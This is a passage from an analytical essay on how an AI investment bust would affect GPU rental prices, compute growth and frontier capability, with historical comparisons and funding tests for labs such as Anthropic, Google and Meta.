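The H100 shows how the two measures can differ. Suppose it rented for $2.00 in January and $2.70 nine months later, a rise of 35%. A straight-line decline over six years would have brought the rent down to $1.75 by then, so $2.70 is 54% above the line. The H200's figures don't fit this method, because its rent is above the line by a smaller percentage than it rose. a16z may have started the H200's line from an earlier, higher rent.

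Rents for most chips held up through the sell-off. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the prices for November 28. The last column converts them to H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Rent per hour | Change in a week | Rent per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% | $2.95 |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% | $6.88 |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% | About $4.20 |
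| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% | About $4.80 |

The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100 but rents for more than twice as much. Its larger memory can hold bigger models, so part of the shortage was evidently of memory rather than speed. A developer whose work fits on H100s could already get compute for much less than one who needs the newest chips.

Older chips stayed in demand too. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* finds that the share of A100 capacity being rented rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026, while the capacity on offer grew 13%. For one open-weight model, the rent to produce a million tokens (pieces of text) at full use was 12 cents on an A100 and 27 cents on an H100. Ornn compared different software setups, so the gap may not come entirely from the chips.

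Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has rented out A100s until 2029. Old halls help keep such chips in use because the owner would have to rebuild the hall to install Nvidia's current racks, which draw 120–140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. An A100 server draws 6.5 kilowatts and can run with air cooling in a hall designed for about 20 kilowatts per rack.

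Used chips were also expensive in autumn 2026. B200s were reselling for 158% of their original price, according to Silicon Data figures reported in Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* (2026).

Ornn's estimates for long leases nevertheless include a large fall in rental prices. In August, it priced a five-year H100 lease at about 60% of the one-month rate. For the average to be that low, the fourth and fifth years have to rent for about 47% of the one-month rate. The equivalent figure for the B200 is 31%. For the H100, 47% of October's $2.74 would be about $1.29 an hour, still twice the running cost in rented space. These are analysts' estimates, and Ornn notes that nobody has to trade at them.

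### SpaceX's price cut

In a November 25 note, SemiAnalysis told its institutional clients that SpaceX had cut its prices for Blackwell chips by 20–35%, from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. The press reports all rely on that note. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) adds that the cut applied only to short rentals of small clusters, not to SpaceX's long contracts.

SemiAnalysis saw signs of a broader cooling in prices, and Parekh lists other evidence of it. In Ornn's index of actual rentals, the B300's price had fallen 24% since mid-October, and the H200's and B200's had fallen 16% and 9% since early November. SpaceX was also offering a cluster of about 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate, because Anthropic might not renew its lease.

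The research firm New Street instead thinks SpaceX made the cut to bring small customers' prices closer to what large customers such as Google already paid. Google's lease fits this view. According to Planet Earth and Beyond's *This Should Pop The AI Bubble*, Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which works out to about $11.50 per chip-hour. But Tunguz (2026), in *How Large is the AI Circle?*, derives a negotiated price of only $5.27 from SpaceX's prospectus. If that is the usual price for large customers, small ones were still paying about twice as much after the cut.

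Ornn's index gives some support to both readings. The index's fall implies that the B300 rented for roughly $14 in mid-October, so SpaceX's old price for that chip was close to the market price, and its new price followed the market down. SpaceX's old price for the B200 was well above anything in the index, so that cut looks more like the end of a premium.

The H200 offer is also less alarming if SpaceX wants tenants for a year or more, because $5 is close to the usual price for a lease that long. According to Ornn's August estimates, a one-year H200 lease normally costs about 80% of the one-month rate, or about $5.20 on a market rate of $6.53.

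Musk says rents are rising for large clusters with the fast connections that training needs, and falling for groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips (IT之家, 2026). He says the average rent SpaceX charges is still going up. His company sells this capacity, so the claim needs independent evidence. It is plausible, though, because a lab cannot easily combine many small clusters for a training run. If he is right, a surplus could make inference and experiments cheaper while a frontier training run stayed expensive.

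Some of the extra supply comes from government restrictions rather than weak AI revenue. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and Parekh expects some of those chips to go to the United States instead. CafeF reports that export limits have already left some Asian markets with spare capacity. Rents could fall as the owners of these chips look for new customers, even if global demand for AI is growing.

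The ordinary supply of chips is also due to grow. In June, JPMorgan forecast that shipments of AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. That extra supply could lower rents by itself, so a fall in rents could be blamed on weak demand only if the total hours customers rented also fell, or at least grew much more slowly.

### Fiber after 2001

People who expect AI compute to become cheap usually cite the American telecom bust. The Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile* (2026) reports an Allianz Research finding that AI investment was growing 46% faster than sales, compared with 32% for telecoms in 2001.

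Brian McCullough writes in *How the Internet Happened* (2018) that by 2004, after the telecom bust, the cost of bandwidth had fallen by more than 90%. In 2005, as much as 85% of American broadband capacity was still unused.

The buyers paid very little for the networks. Global Crossing, which had built cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a Singaporean state-owned company, bought 61.5% of it for $250 million in 2003. Level 3, an American carrier, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt. By 2005, Google was looking for unused fiber to buy.

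The comparison fails mainly because fiber lasts for decades. A cable that lasts 25 years loses a fifth of its life if it lies unused for the first five, while an AI chip that lasts six years would lose five-sixths.

Unused fiber also costs almost nothing to maintain, so owners could keep it until video streaming created demand for it. Better equipment at the ends of a cable let the same fiber carry far more data, which made the glut worse. Better software can get more work out of an AI chip, but the chip's peak speed and memory stay the same.

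AI chips also have far more customers than the fiber did. a16z's *Jevons or Bust* contrasts speculative demand for fiber with the tokens people already use. Google's monthly token count had risen from 480 trillion to 1.3 quadrillion within months. Token counts don't measure what users will pay, and a16z invests in AI companies. But unlike most of the fiber, which never had customers, chips that are already busy would sit idle only if customers left.

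### Ethereum's mining chips

On September 15, 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped rewarding people for calculations. Until then, miners had used graphics chips to compete for newly issued coins. The new system needed almost no computing, so the largest source of income from these chips disappeared in a day.

Miners tried other currencies. Ethereum Classic, the most important, briefly attracted roughly a quarter of Ethereum's former computing power, but much of that left within weeks. Some of the rest moved to other coins. Each currency's total rewards were roughly fixed, so each new miner reduced the others' income. A chip drawing 230 watts uses about 55 cents of electricity a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and most miners soon earned less than that per chip. Miners with very cheap power carried on, and many others switched off their chips, as the pricing rule predicts.

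Used chips fell in price, and gamers bought many of them. Nvidia's RTX 3080, which had a list price of $699, sold secondhand for well over $1,000 at the start of 2022 and for roughly $500–600 late in the year. Much of the fall came before Ethereum ended mining in September, as the price of ether dropped and miners prepared for the change. CoreWeave, which had started as an Ethereum miner, moved into cloud computing. But it bought data center chips to serve AI developers, because gaming chips have too little memory and lack the fast links that large models need.

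Demand from Ethereum mining was much more fragile than demand from AI. Mining's output had essentially one buyer, and a software update removed that buyer overnight. Even a severe AI bust would leave millions of people using models. The Ethereum case is better evidence about supply than about demand, because it shows how quickly owners switch off machines whose earnings no longer cover the cost of their electricity.

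### China's empty AI data centers

China is the closest comparison, since its idle machines included the same kinds of AI chips. Investors and local governments there announced more than 500 data center projects in 2023 and 2024, according to Caiwei Chen (2025) in MIT Technology Review's *China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom. Now many stand unused*. At least 150 were running by the end of 2024, and Chinese media estimated that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused.

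Rent for a server with eight H100s fell 58%, from a high of about 180,000 yuan a month to 75,000. Even at the lower rent, the chips stood idle, partly because many of the data centers were in remote places with cheap power but slow connections to users, and because inexperienced developers had built some of them badly. Other developers had designed theirs for training when customers increasingly wanted inference.

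Reuters reported in July 2025 that the data centers were only 20–30% utilized and that the Chinese government planned to connect them and sell their surplus through a state-run network. Officials were therefore trying to find users for the capacity while the original owners still held it, which is slower than a bankruptcy sale.

By October 2026, good chips were scarce again. SMM, a Chinese price-reporting company, found that within about a week one batch of 128 H200s had been rented and another 256 were no longer available. Its benchmark rent for an H100 server was about 82,500 yuan a month, or roughly $2.10 per chip-hour including tax. That is 10% above the earlier low but less than half the earlier high. Buying a server was not cheap either. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, or 40 months of the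 highest rent it found.

SMM did not track the machines in the centers that were idle in 2024, so the recovery does not show that those centers found customers. American export controls also limited the supply of Nvidia chips in China, which supported their price even while other capacity stood empty. Local governments had subsidized many of the projects to meet political goals, so the owners had less reason to find tenants quickly than a neocloud's lenders would.

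### The price of a training run

Multiplying these rents by the chip-hours a training run needs gives the cost of the run. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour in 16-bit arithmetic, so a run the size of Grok 4's would take about 350 million chip-hours. A million H100s running for 100 days would use 2.4 billion chip-hours. The table covers only the rent for the final run and assumes the chips have fast enough links to work together.

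| Rent per H100-hour | A run the size of Grok 4's | A million H100s for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| $2.74, the price in October 2026 | $950 million | $6.6 billion |
| $1.14, after a fall like China's | $400 million | $2.7 billion |
| $0.62, running cost in rented space | $215 million | $1.5 billion |
| $0.30, running cost in an owned building | $104 million | $0.7 billion |

A 90% fall, like the one in bandwidth prices, would bring the rent down to 27 cents. Owners would start switching off H100s before it got that low, unless they had unusually cheap power or staff.

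A 58% fall seems a more reasonable guide to a bust in which AI remains useful, though a single glut in China is weak evidence. The same money would then buy 2.4 times as much compute. At 62 cents, it would buy 4.4 times as much, which is still less than frontier training compute typically grows in a year.

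## Estimating what slower compute growth would do to capability

Cheaper rents would give developers more compute for their money, but only once. AI models have improved for years while compute grew several-fold every year, so a bust could cost more through slower growth than it gave back through lower prices. The cost depends on which of three things happens:

- Compute keeps growing, but more slowly.
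- Compute stops growing, and labs go on working with the chips that already exist.
- One lab loses most of its compute while other labs keep theirs.

People often apply an estimate for one of these cases to another, although the results differ greatly. None of the cases had clearly happened by late November 2026, when demand for capital equipment continued, according to Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust*.

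Compute growth could also slow without a bust. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. At its earlier pace, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push that to about 2035. Some of the slowdown after a bust might therefore have happened anyway.

### When compute grows more slowly

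The model by Whitfill and colleagues addresses slower growth. It uses four quantities: the time horizon *Y*, the compute *C* that goes into training a model, the compute *E* that goes into experiments, and algorithmic efficiency *A*. When *A* doubles, a training run gives as good a model as a run twice its size gave before. The time horizon therefore depends on the product of efficiency and training compute:

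*Y = F(A × C)*

*F* is whatever rule turns that product into a time horizon. The next equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

*growth rate of A = k × E^λ ÷ A^β*

The constants *k*, *λ* and *β* are positive. More experiments speed up progress, while past progress slows it down because researchers find the easy improvements first.

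Suppose experiment compute grows at a steady rate. If efficiency improves so fast that *A^β* outpaces *E^λ*, its growth rate falls. If efficiency improves too slowly, its growth rate rises. It settles where the two keep pace:

*growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E*

The last step needs one more number, *γ*, the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If a lab always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the same rate, and the result is:

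*growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute*

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates, which implies that *γ* is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold annual growth.

As an example, suppose a lab's research compute has been growing fourfold a year and its time horizon has been doubling every four months. A bust then cuts compute growth to 1.4 times a year, about as fast as the world's stock would grow in 2027 if chip shipments halved every quarter. The new doubling time is:

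*4 months × log 4 ÷ log 1.4 ≈ 16.5 months*

If a lab's models can do 40-hour tasks now, a year later they would be able to do 320-hour tasks at the old pace, but only 66-hour tasks at the new one.

The doubling time would take a few years to get that long, because algorithms keep improving for a while as a result of past growth in experiments. Whitfill and colleagues leave this effect out because it fades within months when compute grows quickly, but it lasts longer when growth is slow. If *λ* and *β* are both 1, the doubling time in the example averages about 8.5 months in the first year and 11.5 months in the second.

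The model also leaves out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues add them, with a weight of 67% in research, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same weights, the doubling time in the example would settle at about 11.5 months if the lab's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, though a lab that can't afford chips probably can't afford to hire that fast.

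### How well the model fits

To check whether *γ* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so the differences within a family come mostly from compute. If *γ* is constant, plotting the log of the time horizon against the log of training compute should give straight lines with the same slope.

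A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so its largest models had less data than was ideal for their size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

The data cover a roughly ten-thousand-fold range of compute, but they come from only two families, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. The test also checks only part of the model. Methods hardly vary within a family, so the results cannot show whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the more doubtful assumption.

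Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, which includes no bust but has growth slowing from about 2028. Under that forecast, AI systems that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would arrive seven years later than the earlier trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

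The levelling off among the largest models could also mean that *γ* falls as compute grows. In a version of the model that allows for this, slower compute growth delays the ability to do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

The dates themselves are probably too late, because they assume that the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months.

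That acceleration is also evidence that time horizon is not strictly proportional to compute. OpenAI's compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate until 2025. Doubling every seven months is growth of about 3.3-fold a year, while doubling every three months is 16-fold. If the two were still proportional, research compute at the leading labs would also be growing about 16-fold a year, but the world's AI compute grew only 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Better training methods or help from AI systems probably account for some of the difference. If those gains continue, slower compute growth will reduce capability less than the model predicts.

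### When compute stops growing

The same model covers a freeze. With *E* constant, Jones's equation has an exact solution:

*A after t years = A at the freeze × (1 + β × g × t)^(1 ÷ β)*

Here *g* is the growth rate of efficiency just before the freeze. Efficiency keeps rising without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If *β* is 1, efficiency rises by the same amount each year.

The table uses a *β* of 1, close to the average that Chan and colleagues use for three subfields of AI research. The other values come from Whitfill and colleagues, who estimate *γ* at 0.454 and past algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year. Each figure is a multiple of the level at the freeze, and the columns for growing compute extend the trends from 2019 to 2025.

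| Years after the freeze | Efficiency, compute growing | Efficiency, compute frozen | Time horizon, compute growing | Time horizon, compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.5 | 11 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 525 | 7.3 | 380 | 2.5 |

The time horizon first doubles about 2.9 years after the freeze, and the next doubling takes another 13 years. Before the freeze, each doubling took seven months.

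These figures depend heavily on the starting rate, which nobody knows well. The 95% interval for the 3.5-fold estimate runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists another estimate, of tenfold a year for all methods together. Starting from that rate, the first doubling would take about 1.6 years and the second another seven.

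### When one lab loses most of its compute

The AI Futures Model simulates how AI development could speed up as AI systems take over research. In 2026, a version adapted for sudden losses of compute gave a median slowdown by a factor of about 6 for a lab left with a tenth of its compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

This version measures capability by all the training a lab has done so far, weighting each FLOP by the efficiency of the methods in use at the time. Past training still counts after a lab loses nine-tenths of its chips, because the lab keeps its best model and can train it further. But a better algorithm found today does not improve training that ended last year, so applying today's efficiency to all past training would make the loss look too small.

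Right after the loss, progress runs at a tenth of its former speed, because the lab adds training at a tenth of the rate. It then partly recovers as better methods make each new FLOP worth more. The lasting slowdown *N* depends on *β* and on *f*, the factor by which research effort falls:

*N = (f × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))*

If research effort falls to a quarter (*f* = 4) and *β* is 1, progress is about 6.3 times slower. The slowdown is close to *f* if ideas hardly get harder to find (*β* near zero), and approaches the full 10 times if they get harder very quickly.

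The baseline is a lab whose compute has already stopped growing. If that lab needs two years to get from one milestone to the next, a lab with a tenth of the compute needs about 12. An industry that stops expanding keeps all its chips, so it corresponds to the two-year case. Applying the sixfold slowdown to a general halt in building would wrongly assume that the industry had also lost 90% of its compute.

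The simulation assumes that the lab cuts experiments, AI researchers and training in equal proportion, and a lab that protected its most useful work might do better. But the simulation also treats training as one continuous run, and a lab that had to start a new model from scratch would fall further behind. Timing also matters somewhat, since the median is nearer 5 for a cut about two years before AI can automate coding. These figures describe the whole frontier only if the lost chips go unused, because another developer could acquire them.

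### Doing more with the same chips

The largest training run could still grow during a freeze. Epoch AI thinks labs could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of the total. OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024, so a lab like it could make the final run at most ten times larger by stopping its experiments. With *γ* at 0.454, a tenfold increase would make the time horizon about 2.8 times longer, but the lab could do this only once.

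Labs can also keep training a model they already have. Chan and colleagues suggest that repeated post-training, the training that follows a model's first long run on text, could help labs avoid training runs that can take three months or more. They are unsure how far this can go.

If methods stay the same, the gains from training a model for longer on the same chips would probably shrink quickly. If a model has trained for 100 days, another 100 days would double its training compute and lengthen its time horizon by about 37%. The next doubling would take 200 more days, and the one after that 400. Better methods would increase the gains from the later days, but some, such as a new model architecture, would require the lab to restart training from scratch.

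Experiments could also need less compute. Researchers already train series of small models and use the trend to predict how a large one will perform. If tests using 1% of the compute of a full-size test were just as informative, a lab could run 100 times as many with the same compute. But small tests may miss improvements that matter only in large models.

### AI systems as researchers

The strongest argument against a cap on capability is that AI systems could replace the missing growth in compute by doing research themselves. In Jones's equation, this changes what counts as research effort. Experiment compute is constant in a freeze, but the amount of AI labor isn't, because more efficient models let the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI labor is the only input and grows in proportion to efficiency, the equation becomes:

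*growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)*

If *λ* is larger than *β*, each improvement makes the next one come faster, even with no added chips. If *λ* is smaller, progress still slows, but less sharply than it would if experiment compute were the only input.

Chan and colleagues use averages of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. With these values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times faster than today within about a year and a half of full automation. But for two of the three subfields behind these averages, the 90% interval includes ratios of *λ* to *β* below 1, at which progress would slow down. Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI that also imply a slowdown. The ratio is 0.95 for labor and compute together, and labor has a 67% weight, so the ratio for labor alone is about 0.64.

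The evidence comes from a period of fast compute growth. Chan and colleagues point out that some gains attributed to research in the historical data may have depended on extra compute. If so, the ratio would be lower when compute is frozen or growing slowly.

A frozen stock of chips could run a very large number of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system uses around 500,000 on a research task of up to eight hours. That is enough for 20 million AI workers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level without becoming more expensive to run. It also assumes that all the chips that serve users are moved to research, which a lab short of money in a bust could hardly afford.

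Labs already use AI for much of their research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and later had AI agents write whole files. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI did about 1% of the company's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people giving only broad oversight, and 26% by August.

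Anthropic measured these shares itself, and code is only one part of research. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time. But OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how useful AI would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or people. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 has added about 6.5 points to the score. Over the long run, efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so a 6.5-point gain would also have to multiply research effort by about 2.7, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

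Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. That rate, compounded, matches the fourfold increase in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported while the company's models gained 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, though they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

Even a 9% gain would help a great deal if compute were frozen. Adding it to the frozen case in the table raises the five-year increase in efficiency from about 7-fold to 20-fold. The time horizon would first double after 1.7 years instead of 2.9, and the next doubling would take 3.4 years instead of 13. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that faster engineering speeds up every part of research, including the wait for experiments to finish. If compute were still growing slowly, a gain of this size would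 mainly delay the slowdown, and growth in the time horizon would eventually become proportional to compute growth again.

The agents' results suggest another limit. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measured how much agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about what newer or differently organized agents could do.

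### Whether better algorithms need bigger training runs

If some algorithmic improvements pay off only at large scale, a freeze would slow algorithmic progress even with plenty of researchers. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most past gains were of this kind. The study estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, the product of a 1,309-fold gain from changes that depend on scale and a gain of about 2.6-fold from everything else.

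Two changes between 2017 and 2023 account for nearly all the scale-dependent gain. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also learned to train on more data relative to a model's size. Both changes save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so their measured benefit grew as compute grew, even in years without a comparable discovery.

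Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme example. Suppose capability equals training compute multiplied by efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the amount of training compute. A developer with 100 units of compute then gains from better algorithms until efficiency reaches 100. After that, capability stays at 10,000 until the developer gets more compute.

They also reply that labs may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stayed constrained, labs would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Progress on small models supports this. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, 700-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year.

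But GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, and researchers could borrow many techniques from work on larger models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves the question open because answering it would require comparing progress at several fixed amounts of training compute. A freeze would provide much better evidence, since labs would have to improve their models without larger training runs.

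### Whether experiments would hold back automated research

AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that a lab short of chips could make up for it with more AI researchers if useful experiments can stay small, because researchers and compute are then good substitutes. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, extra researchers add almost nothing without extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

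In a freeze, the largest training runs would stop growing, so a lab could run about as many full-size experiments as the year before. But it could have many more AI researchers with ideas to test, and most of those ideas would have to wait or be tested only at small scale. More efficient algorithms would not end the shortage. Chan and colleagues explain that such algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion, so experiments would still have to grow with training.

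AI models that do research also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI models for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently finds these models useful, but if its stock of chips is fixed, running them leaves fewer chips for experiments. Compensating for limited data also takes compute. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028, and labs increasingly rely on reinforcement learning instead.

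Some forecasts of rapid progress on fixed hardware leave these limits out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a fixed stock of chips but considers only whether AI labor can replace human labor, so its results can't show whether a shortage of compute for training or experiments would stop the process.

METR (2026) finds that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck is not overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and Whitfill wrote that assessment and also worked on the economics paper, so it is not an independent check.

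A slowdown could also reinforce itself by reducing investment. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute to train still better ones. A reader told Todd that AI depends unusually heavily on rising investment, which pays for both compute and new researchers. Apple, by contrast, had over $250 billion in cash in 2017 and no good way to invest it, so a market crash would have done less harm to the iPhone. Todd answered that further advances might have revived investment by the time a spending cut took effect, and the reader then thought a downward spiral less likely. Todd's answer holds only if models keep improving in the meantime, which is more likely if compute growth slows than if it stops.

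The table collects the estimates, and its last column applies the 9% gain per point where a number can be calculated. If the gain passed 15%, progress could accelerate even without more chips, as long as experiments didn't slow it down.

| What happens to compute | If experiments are the bottleneck | If AI research makes up for part of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Growth falls from 4 times a year to 1.4 | The time horizon's doubling time rises from 4 months to about 16.5 over several years | The doubling time rises more slowly, but to about the same level |
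| Growth stops | The first doubling takes about 2.9 years and the next 13 | The first doubling takes about 1.7 years and the next 3.4 |
| One lab loses nine-tenths of its compute | That lab's progress is about 6 times slower than with its full compute frozen, and at worst nearly 10 times | Still several times slower, because the lab's AI researchers run on the chips it lost |

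## Working out who would keep training

Slower growth in compute would hurt some developers far more than others. Google can pay for research out of advertising profits, while OpenAI still needs investors to cover its losses.

### A test for each developer

Suppose outside funding ends and a developer cuts whatever research spending it can cut quickly. Its position is then:

*Yearly shortfall = research spending it cannot cut − profit from inference − other income*

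*Years it can carry on = cash in hand ÷ yearly shortfall*

Profit from inference here means AI revenue minus the cost of answering users, selling the product and running the company. Long leases raise the shortfall, because a developer owes the rent even if it stops using the chips. A developer with no shortfall can carry on indefinitely, though it may have reached that point by stopping most of its research.

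Anthropic, as a realistic example, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $68 billion a year. In the first half of the year, up to 19 cents of each dollar of revenue went to running models for users and about 19 cents to partner fees and marketing. If another 12 cents go to administration, about half of each dollar is left for research.

The table shows what happens to that budget if revenue and margins fall. It assumes that 70% of the research budget pays for compute and that a fifth of this compute goes to the final training run. The last two columns measure that run in multiples of Grok 4's, first at October's H100 rent and then after a fall in rent like China's.

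| Yearly revenue | Margin before research | Research budget | Final run at $2.74 an hour | Final run at $1.14 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $68 billion | 50% | $34 billion | 5 | 12 |
| $47 billion (30% lower) | 40% | $19 billion | 3 | 7 |
| $34 billion (halved) | 30% | $10 billion | 1.5 | 3.5 |

A lab that lost 30% of its revenue could afford a larger final training run than before if it could rent compute at the new market price. If long leases tied it to the old price, its final run would shrink by almost half. A lab that signed few long leases during the boom could therefore come out of a bust with more compute than a richer rival that signed many.

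### Companies with other profits

The hyperscalers pass the test most easily. At October's rent, a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about the size expected at the frontier at the end of 2026 if the trend holds, would cost $9.5 billion. That is 1.3% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend on capital projects in 2026. If the final run takes a fifth of research compute, the whole program would cost about $47 billion, or 6.5% of that spending. Each company could stop building new data centers and still have plenty of money to train models in those it already owns.

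Google is probably the safest of them. It designs its own chips and has already trained a model across several of its sites. Its rival Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), and must pay the difference if it uses less than it promised, according to Dina's *'We must pay Google the difference'* (2026). As long as Anthropic stays solvent, Google would get paid for idle chips during a bust.

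Meta has no cloud customers to lose, and no cloud revenue either. It already plans to spend more than its advertising business can pay for. In October it was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg controls the company through its share structure, so he could keep training after other shareholders wanted to stop. Transformer adds that even he has to take some account of the share price.

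Microsoft and Amazon have the money to train at the frontier but less reason to do so. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes how both sell compute to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it. If a large tenant failed, either company could use the empty chips for its own models. It could also lower the tenant's rent or buy the tenant, which would be quicker than catching up with its research.

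### Anthropic after its share sale

Anthropic has spent little of what investors gave it. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Tully (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company's business brought in about $3.45 billion more cash than it used in the first half of 2026.

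Reports of the November share sale range from $81 billion to over $100 billion. The lower figure probably leaves out a separate $26 billion sale to business partners. Some of the money went to existing shareholders who sold shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that, before setting the price, Anthropic expected to receive $84.6 billion at $74 a share. At the final price of $83, the same number of shares would bring in about $92 billion. Added to the June figure, that gives Anthropic roughly $224 billion.

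Anthropic's compute bill is also rising quickly. Observer reports that $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, compared with about $39 billion a year at the third quarter's rate of compute spending. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that about half of the $900.9 billion total is due by the end of 2030. That leaves an average of roughly $117 billion a year from October 2027 through 2030.

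Anthropic's other costs are about $18 billion a year at the third quarter's rate, excluding stock-based pay and a non-cash charge for donations. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, the company would be about $21 billion short in the first year and $67 billion short each year after that. Its cash would last until about autumn 2030. If revenue halved at once, the cash would run out around the middle of 2029. Both dates are based on Anthropic raising no more money and not getting out of any of its commitments.

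Anthropic could probably get out of some of its commitments. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals. Almost all of that money would fall due after September 2027.

Anthropic could also cut much of its current research at short notice. It spent roughly $9.8 billion on compute in the third quarter, including $5 billion on short-term commitments. If research took the same share of compute as in the first half, that $5 billion equals more than three-quarters of the spending on research compute. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company wants to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. This would improve its margin while revenue grows but make a fall in revenue more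 dangerous.

### OpenAI without a share sale

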